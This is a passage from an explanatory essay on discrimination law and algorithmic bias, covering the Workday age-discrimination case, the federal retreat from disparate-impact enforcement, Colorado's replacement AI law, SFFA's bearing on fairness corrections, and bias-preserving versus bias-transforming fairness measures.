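In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software is biased. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

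To win on disparate impact, Mobley needs evidence that the software caused a disparity. He does not have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him, or show whether the software copied employers' past decisions or exaggerated them. His own rejections cannot show that the software caused a disparity, because a weak candidate of any age might also be rejected 100 times. Statistics on how the software treated older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be much better evidence, but Workday and its customers hold most of the records.

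The test for the age claim is somewhat different, because the defendant can rely on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier to establish than business necessity, and the claimant cannot win merely by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. A model that penalised long careers might therefore be easier to defend against an age claim than one that penalised women's colleges would be against a sex discrimination claim.

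The dispute over who is responsible may matter as much as the statistics. An employer may not know how its supplier trained the software, and the supplier can say that the employer made the decision. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that making model providers pay for bad classifications would encourage them to improve their products.

### Federal retreat and state law

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but it has not repealed the main statute, Title VII. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" and announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles Title VII complaints, then told its staff to close those based on disparate impact by the end of September. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact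 into Title VII in 1991 and a presidential order cannot remove it.

The retreat has more effect where disparate impact rests on agency rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its rules applying the theory to organisations that receive its funding. Private individuals had been unable to sue under such rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so federal enforcement was the main way to apply them. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its credit discrimination regulation.

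State law has become more important as a result. Massachusetts settled with Earnest three months after the president's order. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The second ban would apply to a hiring model with the same flaw as the hypothetical bank's model.

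Colorado went furthest, with a 2024 AI Act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

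The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists what legislators removed, including the duty of care, impact assessments and reports to the state attorney general. Developers also no longer have to give their customers summaries of training data or warn them of known discrimination risks, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. These provisions were the most likely to reveal historical bias before it harmed anyone.

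In Colorado, people who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct inaccurate personal information, but this does little about bias in accurate records. Ben Ortiz could correct a mistyped income, but the harm comes from the weight the model gives his postcode, which would already be correct.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that, under the replacement law, developers and users cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract. The law firm expects that this liability may lead companies to keep testing and managing risks even though the statute no longer requires it.

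### Two theories of equality

A company that finds a racial disparity in its model may face legal trouble whether or not it corrects the disparity. Xiang traces the problem to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under *anticlassification*, the law should stop institutions from treating individuals differently because of traits such as race. Under *antisubordination*, it should undo the effects of past discrimination, which may require taking race into account. President Lyndon Johnson defended the second view in 1965 by comparing Black Americans to a runner kept in chains for years, for whom the race would not be fair just because the chains were removed at the starting line.

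The Supreme Court has moved towards anticlassification. Its earlier decisions on university admissions rejected racial quotas and point systems but let admissions officers consider race as one factor among many. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it struck down these less explicit uses of race too and ruled that race must never count against an applicant.

Xiang argues that the same reasoning could make many methods of reducing algorithmic bias unlawful. An admissions officer could monitor the racial make-up of a class without specifying how much race mattered, but a developer has to specify it because a fairness method needs a formula, a threshold or a weight. Reweighting, for example, can make one rejected applicant's record count for twice as much as another's because of race.

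But a model that ignores race is still not neutral, because other features reveal race. Xiang therefore thinks that work on algorithmic fairness leans towards antisubordination. Without some information about race, developers cannot check whether a model disadvantages Black applicants or train it not to.

The 2023 decision concerned admissions, and it does not settle how courts should treat a model whose developer used race only during training. Changing the weight of an old record does not itself deny anyone a place, but it can change who gets the next loan. An earlier case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), suggests the legal risk of changing a selection process because of its racial results. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates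 who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

### Is amplification safer to correct?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that correcting a model that merely mirrors social bias may lead to complaints of illegal affirmative action. But if the model adds to the bias, they argue, correcting the addition "should eliminate affirmative action concerns". On this view, the invented bank could safely reduce its model's 30-point gap to the archive's 20 points, but reducing it to zero would carry more legal risk.

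They give two reasons. The first is that fairness methods can avoid classifying people by race. They rely on Deborah Hellman's argument that using race to decide which other factors a model should include is not necessarily disparate treatment. But this reason has nothing to do with amplification. The bank can use a method that doesn't classify people by race on the whole 30-point gap. A court that objects to racial classification may object just as much to a method that does classify them, even if the bank uses it only on the last 10 points.

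Their second reason, which is more relevant, is that the correction removes a harm the system itself introduced, so it only returns people to the position they would have been in without the system. That looks more like repairing a faulty product than redistributing opportunities. The correction also has a natural stopping point, which the Court found lacking in university admissions.

It is hard to show what would have happened without the system. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim that minorities would fare less badly if courts did not use COMPAS, but their experiment does not establish this because it included no decisions by unaided judges. Similarly, if a bank's current loan officers are more biased than its model, minority applicants are better off with the model than with the officers, even though the model amplifies the gap in its historical data.

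A model can also appear to amplify bias under one measure but not another, as one of Zou and Khern-am-nuai's mortgage models did. A bank that justified a correction using the ratio of approval rates could expect an unsuccessful applicant to challenge it using the difference between them.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that developers can often reduce amplification without using race to adjust anything. Hall and colleagues found that amplification varied with network size, training length and other ordinary settings. The bank could train several models, measure the gap in each and, among those that are about equally accurate, choose the one with the least amplification. It would still need racial data to measure the gap, and a strict court might object to its motive, but every applicant would face the same model and the bank would not weight any record by race. Reflection is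 harder to remove this way, because a model that fits biased labels well will tend to reproduce their gap.

If the bank corrects only the amplification, it may lower the risk of a reverse discrimination complaint but keep most of the risk of a disparate impact complaint. Its approval rates would return to those in the historical data, 60% for majority applicants and 40% for minority applicants. The minority rate would still be only two-thirds of the majority rate, and a claimant could argue that this disparity is also unlawful.

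### Measures that preserve the status quo

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use EU law to argue for a nearly opposite position in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They divide fairness measures into two kinds according to how each would rate a model that predicts every label correctly. A *bias-preserving* measure always gives such a model a perfect result, while a *bias-transforming* measure may not, because disparities in the labels can count against the model.

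A model that copies the bank's loan officers exactly makes no errors in either group when measured against their decisions, so it passes any test that compares error rates. It fails a test that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Amsterdam's chosen measure for its welfare model, the share of each group wrongly flagged, is also bias-preserving, because a model that reproduced the old labels perfectly would score zero for every group.

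BiasAmp belongs in the same category because it is also zero when a model exactly reproduces the bias in its data. The correction that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider legally safest in the United States therefore preserves the status quo.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law aims at *substantive equality*, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating people consistently. A company that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people may cause indirect discrimination and then have to justify it. The researchers instead recommend bias-transforming measures, particularly one that compares outcomes among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income.

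That measure would expose the officers' double standard on income. It works less well when the legitimate factor results from injustice. If the city's main employer had refused to hire minority workers, comparing only people with equal savings would hide much of the damage. Someone has to decide which differences a lender may take into account, which raises the dispute between Hellman and Eidelson again.

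Bias-transforming measures can also do harm when a recorded difference is real and the right decision depends on it, as with Ionescu and colleagues' simulated patients. The case for these measures is strongest when an institution distributes loans or jobs using labels it has good reason to distrust.

### Do these rules go too far or not far enough?

The Trump administration objects that rules against disparate impact push companies to balance their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. A second presidential order, in December 2025, added that Colorado's first law might "force AI models to produce false results". This criticism has some merit when the labels are accurate, because a lender that had to equalise default predictions for groups with different default rates would predict the wrong risk for some borrowers. But when the labels record prejudice, a prediction can match them and still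 be wrong about the applicant, as in Blum and Stangl's example of qualified women whom managers had rejected.

Cost is a more practical objection. An impact assessment takes up a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's, and Article 10 requires judgements about historical bias on which experts disagree. European legislators partly accepted the cost objection when they delayed the high-risk rules. In Colorado, Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News.

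Karagianni thinks the AI Act is too narrow. She says it treats bias as a technical fault that developers can test for and fix, rather than a product of unequal power in society. The phrase "gender equality" appears in only two recitals and in one article about voluntary codes of conduct. The Act does not require *intersectional* audits, which examine combinations of traits, and it relies heavily on companies to check themselves. Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems*, also conclude that existing law does not adequately address systemic bias in data.

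Karagianni's point about combinations matches the warning that Amsterdam received about migrant women. But testing more combinations makes each group smaller and the results less certain, so a legal duty would need to specify how much evidence is enough. Her complaint about self-checking is harder to answer. The Digital Omnibus gives national equality bodies a right to obtain companies' documentation through the authorities that supervise AI, which could help them investigate, but a company that has not yet had to examine its data may have little to hand over.
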